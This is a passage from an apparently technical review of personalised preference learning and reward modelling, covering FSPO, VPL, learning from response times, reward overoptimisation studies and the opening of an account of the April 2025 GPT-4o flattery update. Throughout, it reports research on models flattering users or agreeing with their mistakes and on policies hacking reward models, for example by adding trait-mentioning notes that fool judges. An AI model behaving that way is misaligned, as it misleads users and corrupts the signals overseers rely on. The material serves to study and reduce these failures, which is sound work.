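In practice, a few answers distinguish fewer users than that. If 80% of users choose the same response to each question, each answer carries about 0.72 bits of information instead of 1, and eight answers distinguish roughly 55 kinds of user. Mistakes also reduce the number, because if one of the eight answers may be wrong, each user could produce nine different sequences. The answers can then identify at most 28 users with certainty, by the same reasoning that limited ANOLE to 18 candidates.

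The model doesn't have to identify the user, because two people who would prefer the same answers to their future questions can share a reward, however different they are in other ways. Singh and colleagues restricted the input on purpose because they thought a model with so little information about invented users would transfer better to real ones. The restriction also let them prepare responses in advance for every possible set of answers from a participant in their human study.

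### A million choices by invented people

FSPO needs many comparisons from each of many people. Collecting these is expensive, so Singh and colleagues had language models generate over a million of them in three areas. The first is reviews of films and books, for users who want them positive or negative, and short or long. The second is explanations for readers at different levels of education. The third, Roleplay, is general questions from 1,500 personas, each built from an age, a gender and a location.

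The idea comes from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many randomly varied simulations so that the real world is more likely to resemble something it has practised. The same approach works with invented users only if they differ from one another. Language models tend to repeat themselves. When Llama 3.2 3B, the small model used in the study, answered the same question ten times, the answers had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 is the highest. Singh and colleagues therefore had the models first list different viewpoints and then write an answer from each. If the question was how to learn to cook, for example, one answer could suggest watching videos, another buying a recipe book and another taking a class. When several models wrote answers this way, the average similarity fell to 0.71.

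Each user's choices also have to be consistent. If a persona doesn't mention food, the labelling model may choose a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a persona left a choice open, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the persona that would lead to the same choice in future. This reduced the labels' average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13, which is roughly the difference between a labeller who repeats a choice 67% of the time and one who repeats it 97% of the time. The researchers also discarded pairs on which the choice depended on the order of the responses. They generated new data if users disagreed too much, because meta-learning needs tasks that have something in common.

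### Results with invented users

FSPO's responses for invented users beat the original Llama model's 87% of the time, averaged over the three areas. GPT-4o judged the responses and was given the user's persona. The table gives the results for Roleplay, on questions and users that were not in the training data.

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no further training | 63.2% |
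| Variational preference learning | 67.3% |
| Ordinary IPO training, the same for all users | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true persona | 90.9% |

With the written description, FSPO did almost as well as the original model did when it had the persona itself. But ordinary IPO, which ignores who made each choice, won 72.4% of the time, so a large part of FSPO's lead over the original model probably comes from preference training in general. FSPO's lead over ordinary IPO, ten points without a description and 18 with one, is a better measure of the benefit of personalisation. FSPO did no better than ordinary IPO with one example (65.7%) or four (72.1%), and reached 82.6% only with eight.

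The judge used much the same procedure that had produced the training labels. These win rates therefore show that the model learned GPT-4o's predictions of what a persona would like, which may differ from what a real person who fits that description likes.

### Results with real people

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and balanced the group by gender and continent. Participants first chose between pairs of responses, and these choices became the examples in the prompt. They then saw pairs of answers to new questions, with one answer from FSPO and the other from a comparison model, in random order. The study used 11 questions.

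Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a version trained to imitate the data set's varied answers 72.3% of the time. The headline result of 70% is the average of the two. A statistical test found that chance was unlikely to explain these preferences, but it treated every judgement as independent even though each person made several.

Neither comparison model had gone through ordinary IPO training, which won 72.4% of the time with the invented users. The study therefore shows that people liked FSPO's answers, but not how much their own choices in the prompt contributed. Giving each participant some answers based on another participant's choices would have tested this. If people liked those answers just as much, the model would be writing better answers for everyone.

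Training on invented users leaves other questions open. GPT-4o added details to each persona until the persona determined nearly every choice, whereas real people are often undecided or change their minds. The preferences a language model gives a 23-year-old man in Africa may be stereotypes, and a model trained on such personas could learn to apply a stereotype to a user after a few answers that fit it. Singh and colleagues also used only harmless subjects, such as travel and recipes, and left out the moral and political questions on which PRISM's participants disagreed.

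### Compressing the comparisons into a vector

FSPO keeps the user's comparisons in the prompt as text. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, compresses them into a short list of numbers $z$, much like the task embeddings that PEARL infers for robots. An encoder network takes the user's comparisons $C$ and produces a bell curve $q(z \mid C)$ over possible values of $z$. A reward model then scores each response using a value drawn from this curve. Training maximises

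$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}, z) - r(\text{rejected}, z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is large when the reward model correctly predicts the user's other choices. The second term keeps the curve close to a standard one, $p(z)$, so the encoder moves away from it only when the comparisons justify it. If half the users prefer detailed answers and half prefer short ones, VPL can learn to place the two groups at different values of $z$. The width of the curve shows how much uncertainty about a user remains, and Poddar and colleagues used this to choose the most informative questions.

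The rewards can differ greatly in scale between users, because if someone always prefers the same kind of answer, a larger reward gap always fits their choices slightly better. A policy trained for all users at once would then mostly serve the users with the largest rewards. Poddar and colleagues prevent this by scoring outcomes through pairwise comparisons, which keeps the rewards within a fixed range. The policy can also take $z$ as an input and learn different behaviour for different values of $z$, whereas methods that only change the prompt rely on one policy to interpret the prompt. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) further develops the approach of giving the policy $z$.

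Poddar and colleagues report that VPL predicted choices 10% to 25% better than earlier reward models on language data with conflicting preferences. Singh and colleagues object that those tests involved only a few artificial users, such as one who always wants helpfulness and another who always wants honesty. With 1,500 artificial users, VPL did worse than ordinary IPO.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapts VPL to language models as a baseline for its own method, which puts a persona of the user into a reward model's prompt. In the PRISM tests described earlier, neither representing the user as a vector nor describing the user in the prompt did clearly better than using one reward model for everyone.

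### A theorem about binary choices

More examples improved FSPO's results. But in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove that one kind of learner would not recover a user's reward exactly, however many examples it saw.

They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that each type of person has their own weights $\theta$, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. For each comparison, $\phi$ is the difference between the features of the two responses, and the label $z$ (no longer an embedding) is +1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose. The learner is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the attention layers in a transformer. After $M$ examples, its prediction for a new pair is

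$$P(z_{\text{new}} = +1) = \sigma\Big(\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j \phi_j\Big)^{\top} U\, \phi_{\text{new}}\Big)$$

The learner multiplies each label by its feature difference and averages the results. It then multiplies the average by a matrix $U$, which training has fixed, and uses the product as its estimate of the person's weights. As the examples accumulate, the average settles at

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^{\top}\theta\big)\,\phi\big]$$

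The function tanh is nearly a straight line close to zero but flattens out at 1. Doubling a weak preference therefore almost doubles the average, while doubling a strong one barely changes it. The predictions are right for everyone only if multiplying by the same $U$ converts $\mu(\theta)$ back into $\theta$ for every possible person, and no fixed $U$ can do this because $\mu(\theta)$ is not proportional to $\theta$. By the theorem, some people's choice probabilities therefore stay wrong even with unlimited examples and perfect training.

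Sun and colleagues prove this with a single feature that differs by +1 or −1 in each comparison, so $U$ is a number. The table shows what happens if $U$ is 2.16, the value that suits someone whose weight on the feature is 1.

| Person's weight | True chance of choosing the favoured option | Average after unlimited examples | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 88% |
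| 6 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 90% |

With one feature, the learner underestimates strong preferences but still predicts the right choice every time. With several features, it can also predict the wrong choice. Suppose there are two features, each of which differs by +1 or −1 at random, and a person's weights for them are 3 and 1. The average settles at 0.86 and 0.10, a ratio of more than 8 to 1. If the weights were 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio would stay close to 3 to 1, so no single $U$ corrects both cases. A learner that used the first average as the person's weights would expect them to give up as much as eight units of the second feature to gain one unit of the first, when they would actually give up at most three.

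### What the theorem leaves open

The same choices contain enough information to avoid this error. In the one-feature case, a person with a weight of 3 chooses the favoured option 95.3% of the time, and the log-odds of that choice, $\ln(0.953/0.047)$, equal the weight of 3. With more features, logistic regression estimates the weights by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. If the features are known and vary in every direction, its estimates approach the true weights as the number of choices grows.

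The theorem therefore applies only to learners that just average and multiply. Sun and colleagues call adaptation from binary labels "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures", but their proof doesn't support this. Their review of earlier research mentions transformers that perform gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, which is enough to fit a logistic regression. The theorem also doesn't cover FSPO, which uses a full pretrained language model.

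They also argue that a binary choice reveals only which option a person prefers, not how strongly. That is true of a single choice, but over many choices, strength can be inferred from how often the person makes the opposite choice on similar pairs, if the Bradley-Terry model describes their behaviour. It can't be recovered from someone who always chooses the same way, and eight answers are far too few to estimate a frequency accurately. Extra information about strength could therefore be useful, even though it isn't always necessary.

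### Adding response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues use a standard model from psychology, in which evidence for one option builds up with some random variation until it reaches a threshold. The speed at which it builds is the reward difference $d$ between the options. The average label and the average response time $t$ are then

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh\big(\tfrac{1}{2}d\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh\big(\tfrac{1}{2}d\big)}{2d}$$

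Dividing the first by the second cancels the tanh and leaves $2d$. For reward differences of 1, 3 and 6, the average times are 0.231, 0.151 and 0.083 in the model's units, and the ratios are 2, 6 and 12. The ratio is linear in the reward difference, so one fixed matrix can handle it. Sun and colleagues prove that the same simple learner, given these ratios, converges on the right answer for any new person.

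The proof takes its averages over $K$ people with identical weights who all answer the same comparison, and the guaranteed error vanishes only as $K$ grows. This matters for personalisation because one user who answers each question once supplies neither average. If many identical people did answer each comparison, the share choosing each option would already reveal the reward difference, without any timing data.

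In simulations, response times helped with people unlike those in the training data. Sun and colleagues trained the simple learner and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on two groups of simulated people, then tested both learners on a third group with different weights.

| Learner | People tested | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Familiar | 93.6% | 87.8% |
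| Linear attention | Unfamiliar | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 | Familiar | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2 | Unfamiliar | 69.4% | 87.5% |

Accuracy fell somewhat for familiar people, perhaps because individual response times are very noisy. Without response times, GPT-2 scored poorly on unfamiliar people, so a larger transformer can have the same weakness after this training.

The researchers also used data from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of snacks, knowing they would receive one item from the chosen pair at random. With 16 examples from unfamiliar people, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%. Sun and colleagues report no results for logistic regression fitted to each new person's choices, which would have shown whether the response times or a better learner accounted for the improvement.

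They acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect. Response times would also be harder to interpret for chatbot answers than for snacks, because someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, and a slow response may only mean that the person was interrupted.

### Whether personalised models agree with mistakes

Information about a user can also lead a model to agree with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. The evidence comes from models that receive a profile, stored memories or past conversations in the prompt, which is how most commercial chatbots personalise their answers.

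Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students. They asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Without context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses were sycophantic, compared with 36% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 73% of GPT-4.1 Mini's. Adding a memory profile of a student raised these rates by about 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, respectively. Adding the full conversations instead raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly with either.

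The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues separated the effect of the user's own profile from that of extra text in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, and counted agreement as a failure only if the claim called for correction or doubt. Placing the user's own profile just before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another person's profile made little difference, and a long text about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate. The users were invented, so these figures don't show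 how often profiles cause such failures in real use.

Memories can also make factual answers less accurate. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions with a definite answer after the user had said something that pointed to a wrong one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% correctly without memory and 56% to 63% with seven different memory systems. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of memories and questions that provoke failure, and counted a model as failing if any of three attempts was sycophantic. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97%. This shows that nearly all these models can fail in this way, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

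Reducing the problem tends to reduce useful personalisation as well. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only where appropriate, it handled conflicts between memory and evidence better in some setups, but its performance on tasks that needed the user's preferences fell by 13 to 21 points. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories most similar to the question. The strictest setting cut sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%, but the models failed 97% of the tasks that required a memory.

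None of these studies tested a model trained like FSPO, for which the risk is more direct. A model given a profile may guess that the user would like agreement, but comparisons can show that the user prefers it. If a user picks the more flattering answer in most of eight comparisons, a model that has learned to predict their choices well should flatter them, even when they are wrong. Filtering out irrelevant memories wouldn't help, because the method is meant to use those choices. Singh and colleagues warn that FSPO could reinforce users' biases, and leave safeguards to future work.

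## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too hard

Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could train a summariser against their reward model before its scores became useless. Using an early version of the reward model, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the reward model's predicted preference for the summaries kept rising while the labellers' actual preference fell.

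In an example from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to start gymnastics. An overoptimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", though he had mentioned none, and ends in swearing. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones, so quality began to fall roughly where the policy's scores rose above the human range.

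Simpler measures of quality fail in the same way. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, a word-overlap score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing this curve precisely would take many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and they treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher score. On these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

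They optimised against the proxy reward in two ways, best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but shifts the distribution of responses, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

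If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold score, with the starting policy at 0. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the reward rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the gains disappear. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning breaks down very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

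For illustration, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d = \alpha / 2\beta = 2$. The true reward therefore peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-$n$ reaches with about 150 responses.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
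| 20 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.53 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 responses gives a slightly worse result than choosing from five. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha$ at 0.36 and $\beta$ at 0.12, $d$ is 7.4 at the peak, the KL divergence is about 55, and the true reward is 0.89. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, and reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

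Gao and colleagues list the winning responses to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored this response at 0.55, above the right answer. The experiment measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model. It doesn't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want, which the researchers regard as their main limitation.

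### Reward model size, labels and the KL penalty

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true reward fell. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every reward model size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased, so a larger model mainly slowed the loss of gains.

More labels also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing, while 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. These reward models had never trained on preferences before, so the threshold may not apply to one prepared by meta-learning.

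The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but the true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty is widely used, but at any given KL divergence it raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence on the same gold-score curve, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

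DPO and similar methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

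### Why high scores stop meaning good responses

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model has made an error in its favour. Choosing the highest score selects for both. If true quality and error are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a response with proxy score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

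If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. Expected quality still rises with the score, so errors of this kind make the score too optimistic but can't explain why further optimisation makes responses worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. Suppose longer answers were nearly always better in the labelled comparisons, but none of the answers exceeded 500 words. The reward model can learn that longer is better, and it has no examples near 3,000 words to correct this. Training moves the policy towards such lengths because they earn more reward, so the policy ends up producing the answers on which the reward model's errors are largest.

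### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty should help by keeping the policy close to familiar responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the starting model's chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy behaves like the starting model 99% of the time and produces one of these high-scoring responses the other 1%. Its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15. If it instead produced a response scoring above a million once in every 100,000 responses, its average score would still rise by at least 10, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003. By using ever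 rarer responses, a policy can reach any average score at a KL divergence as close to zero as it likes. If the extreme scores are errors, its responses are no better than before.

The same trick fails with a normal distribution, which has light tails. Making scores more than 1,000 standard deviations above the mean appear 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is true of most language model training. It also assumes that true quality is light-tailed, so that a policy this close to the starting model can't be much better or worse on average. The errors don't have to be independent of quality. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely produce a different policy. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed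 and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets quality rise without limit.

Existing reward models seem closer to the light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens with extremely high scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

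Their reassuring theorem then implies that, with light-tailed errors, quality should have kept rising in Gao's experiments. They suggest that it fell because errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model could score very good and very bad responses exactly right but make large random errors on middling ones. Its errors would average out to zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores would all go to middling responses.

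More recent work has produced heavy tails by attacking a reward model directly. During such an attack in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the true reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. It was much steadier under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy more heavily for making very rare responses common. In the example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from about 11.5 for the first policy to about 18.4 for the second as the trick becomes more extreme, while the KL divergence falls.

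### Ensembles and the errors they share

If separate reward models make different errors, a response that one of them scores too highly may get a lower score from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles that use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-$n$, these ensembles kept the true reward from falling, but averaging the scores did not when 25% of the labels were wrong. With PPO, these ensembles reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

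Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined when reward models make different errors. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed much more about responses that one of them had selected from many candidates. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave these responses clearly lower scores, while those from the same run tended to overrate them too.

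Ensembles of reward models from several pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Some errors came from the preference data and appeared in every reward model, so there was no disagreement for the ensemble to penalise. For example, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, policies trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

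### Fresh labels and newer reward models

Another remedy is to label the new policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into $k$ such rounds should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final true reward, if each round starts from the previous round's policy and the coefficients stay the same.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold model as the labeller. After one round, the true reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed above its starting level, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and a little overoptimisation remained. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds added little, though it helped more when the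 reward models were larger.

The most reliable procedure was to restart the policy from the original model in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round, as Gao and colleagues assume in their calculation, often failed to recover once they had overoptimised. New labels can correct the reward model, but the policy may keep what it learned from the reward model's earlier errors.

Some newer methods change the reward model or the training instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on it did not need a KL penalty, while those trained on the original reward model did much worse without one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy make little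 difference, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in the paper's tests. However, a GPT model judged the RLHF results, and a policy can exploit errors that the judge shares with the reward model.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. Its theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

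$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. At most, they let the policy pick the best of $2M$ responses, and the maximum of many random draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

If $p$ is 1, the limit is about $3.5\sigma$ for 200 comparisons and about $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000. The useful KL divergence rises only from about 6 to 13. Moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

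The theorem assumes that the comparisons are the only information about which responses are good. A reward model adapted from ten answers also uses information from earlier tasks, so the formula's limit doesn't apply to it. How much those earlier comparisons should count for a new user is an open question.

### MetaRM: keeping the scores apart

As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt can all start to receive similar scores. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, measured this by sampling two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found that the differences in reward varied less and less as training went on. Their remedy, which first appeared in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), uses meta-learning to keep the reward model discriminating without collecting new labels. It starts by measuring how far apart the scores $r_i$ of $k$ new responses to a prompt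 are:

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big)$$

In this formula $\sigma$ is the logistic function again. Two responses with equal scores contribute $\sigma(0)$ = 0.5 to the sum, and two that differ by 2 points contribute 0.88. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and take a temporary gradient step that increases $J$.
2. With these temporary parameters, calculate the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the original human comparisons.
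3. Go back to the parameters from before the temporary step and update them with the gradient of that loss.

The inner step here uses no labels and only spreads out the reward model's scores for the new responses, whereas MAML's inner step learns from labels for a new task. The outer step trains the model to rank the responses in the human comparisons correctly after that spreading. Dou and colleagues argue that this makes the model learn more from comparisons that also help separate the new responses. Its scores became more spread out, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed about the same.

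They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters for several rounds, updating the reward model between rounds. The table shows how often human judges preferred its responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning, on 100 prompts per task. Many of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
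| Helpfulness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

With only 100 prompts, any one of the final drops could be chance, but all three tasks show a drop, and GPT-4's judgements also fell in the same rounds. In the dialogue tasks, the reward was still rising in round four. MetaRM therefore seems to postpone overoptimisation, and Dou and colleagues still needed judgements from people or GPT-4 to know when to stop.

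The best rounds also beat ordinary PPO and DPO. However, the researchers did not compare them with PPO continued for the same number of rounds, so some of the advantage may come from longer training.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if its scores are too close together. MetaRM addresses this by spreading out the scores, which makes training faster but doesn't make the scores right. $J$ rises just as much when a bad response moves above a good one as when the reverse happens. Only the original comparisons keep the order right, and they contain few responses like the new ones.

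### Hard optimisation against a few-label reward model

Nobody appears to have published curves like Gao's for a reward model adapted from a few labels. Hejna and Sadigh trained robots on such reward models, but they kept collecting new answers during training, which could correct the models' errors. Cai and colleagues left policy optimisation for future work.

The closest language model experiment is in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026). It adapted a reward model with about 50 examples and used it to train a policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. The policy moved towards the target preference, so a reward learned from few examples can steer a language model. The experiment does not show how far training can go before true quality falls.

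In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy trained with PPO on a personalised Bradley-Terry reward model learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits. This raised its score a lot but barely improved the answer. The notes could also fool the language model used as a judge. A reward model that had to write a critique before scoring was harder to fool.

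High accuracy on held-out comparisons would not rule out such failures. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase to which the reward model wrongly gives the top score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a system that picks the best of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of picking one with the phrase. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to use the phrase every time.

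Experiments with ordinary reward models support this caution. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Better test questions can strengthen the link. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses of similar general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's needs. Accuracy on these pairs predicted the results of best-of-$n$ and PPO better than accuracy on earlier personalisation benchmarks did. Such a benchmark can help a developer choose a reward model, but not decide when to stop optimising against it.

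### Errors in a shared starting point

Meta-learning may add a further risk, that all the reward models adapted from one starting point could inherit the same error, though this is an inference that no study seems to have tested. Eisenstein and colleagues trained all their reward models for a task on the same preference data, yet those from the same pretraining run shared more errors than those from different runs. A common starting point can therefore add to the errors that shared data causes. Reward models adapted from a meta-trained starting point share their pretraining and most of their preference training, and a few labels may change them very little.

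Suppose the starting point gives too much reward for long answers. If the reward model is a weighted sum of features, comparing two answers of equal length doesn't change the weight on length. If each user answers ten questions about the tone of equally long answers, each gets a reward model that is right about tone but still rewards length too much. A policy trained on any of these models could learn to write answers that are too long. Because the models share the error, an ensemble of them wouldn't reveal it, and asking users about pairs on which the models disagree wouldn't target length.

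Meta-training should also remove many errors, because it uses far more comparisons than one user could supply. A reward model trained from scratch on ten answers would almost certainly contain more errors in total, but they would differ more from user to user. The errors left after meta-training are the ones none of its comparisons exposed, and they could affect every user at once.

Researchers could test whether a reward model's errors come from its starting point by optimising a policy hard against one user's reward model. They would then score the policy's responses with other models adapted for the same user, some from the same starting point and some from independently trained starting points. If the models from the same starting point gave high scores but the independent ones and the user did not, the starting point would probably be the source of the error.

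## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy broadly, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. This definition covers any trick that makes an answer look better to the person judging it, including agreeing with that person.

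OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, starting with *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a brief post published on 29 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and describes the training, the tests and the decision to release.

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's teams test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one updated model. The final stage of training is reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose weights affect how the model behaves. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

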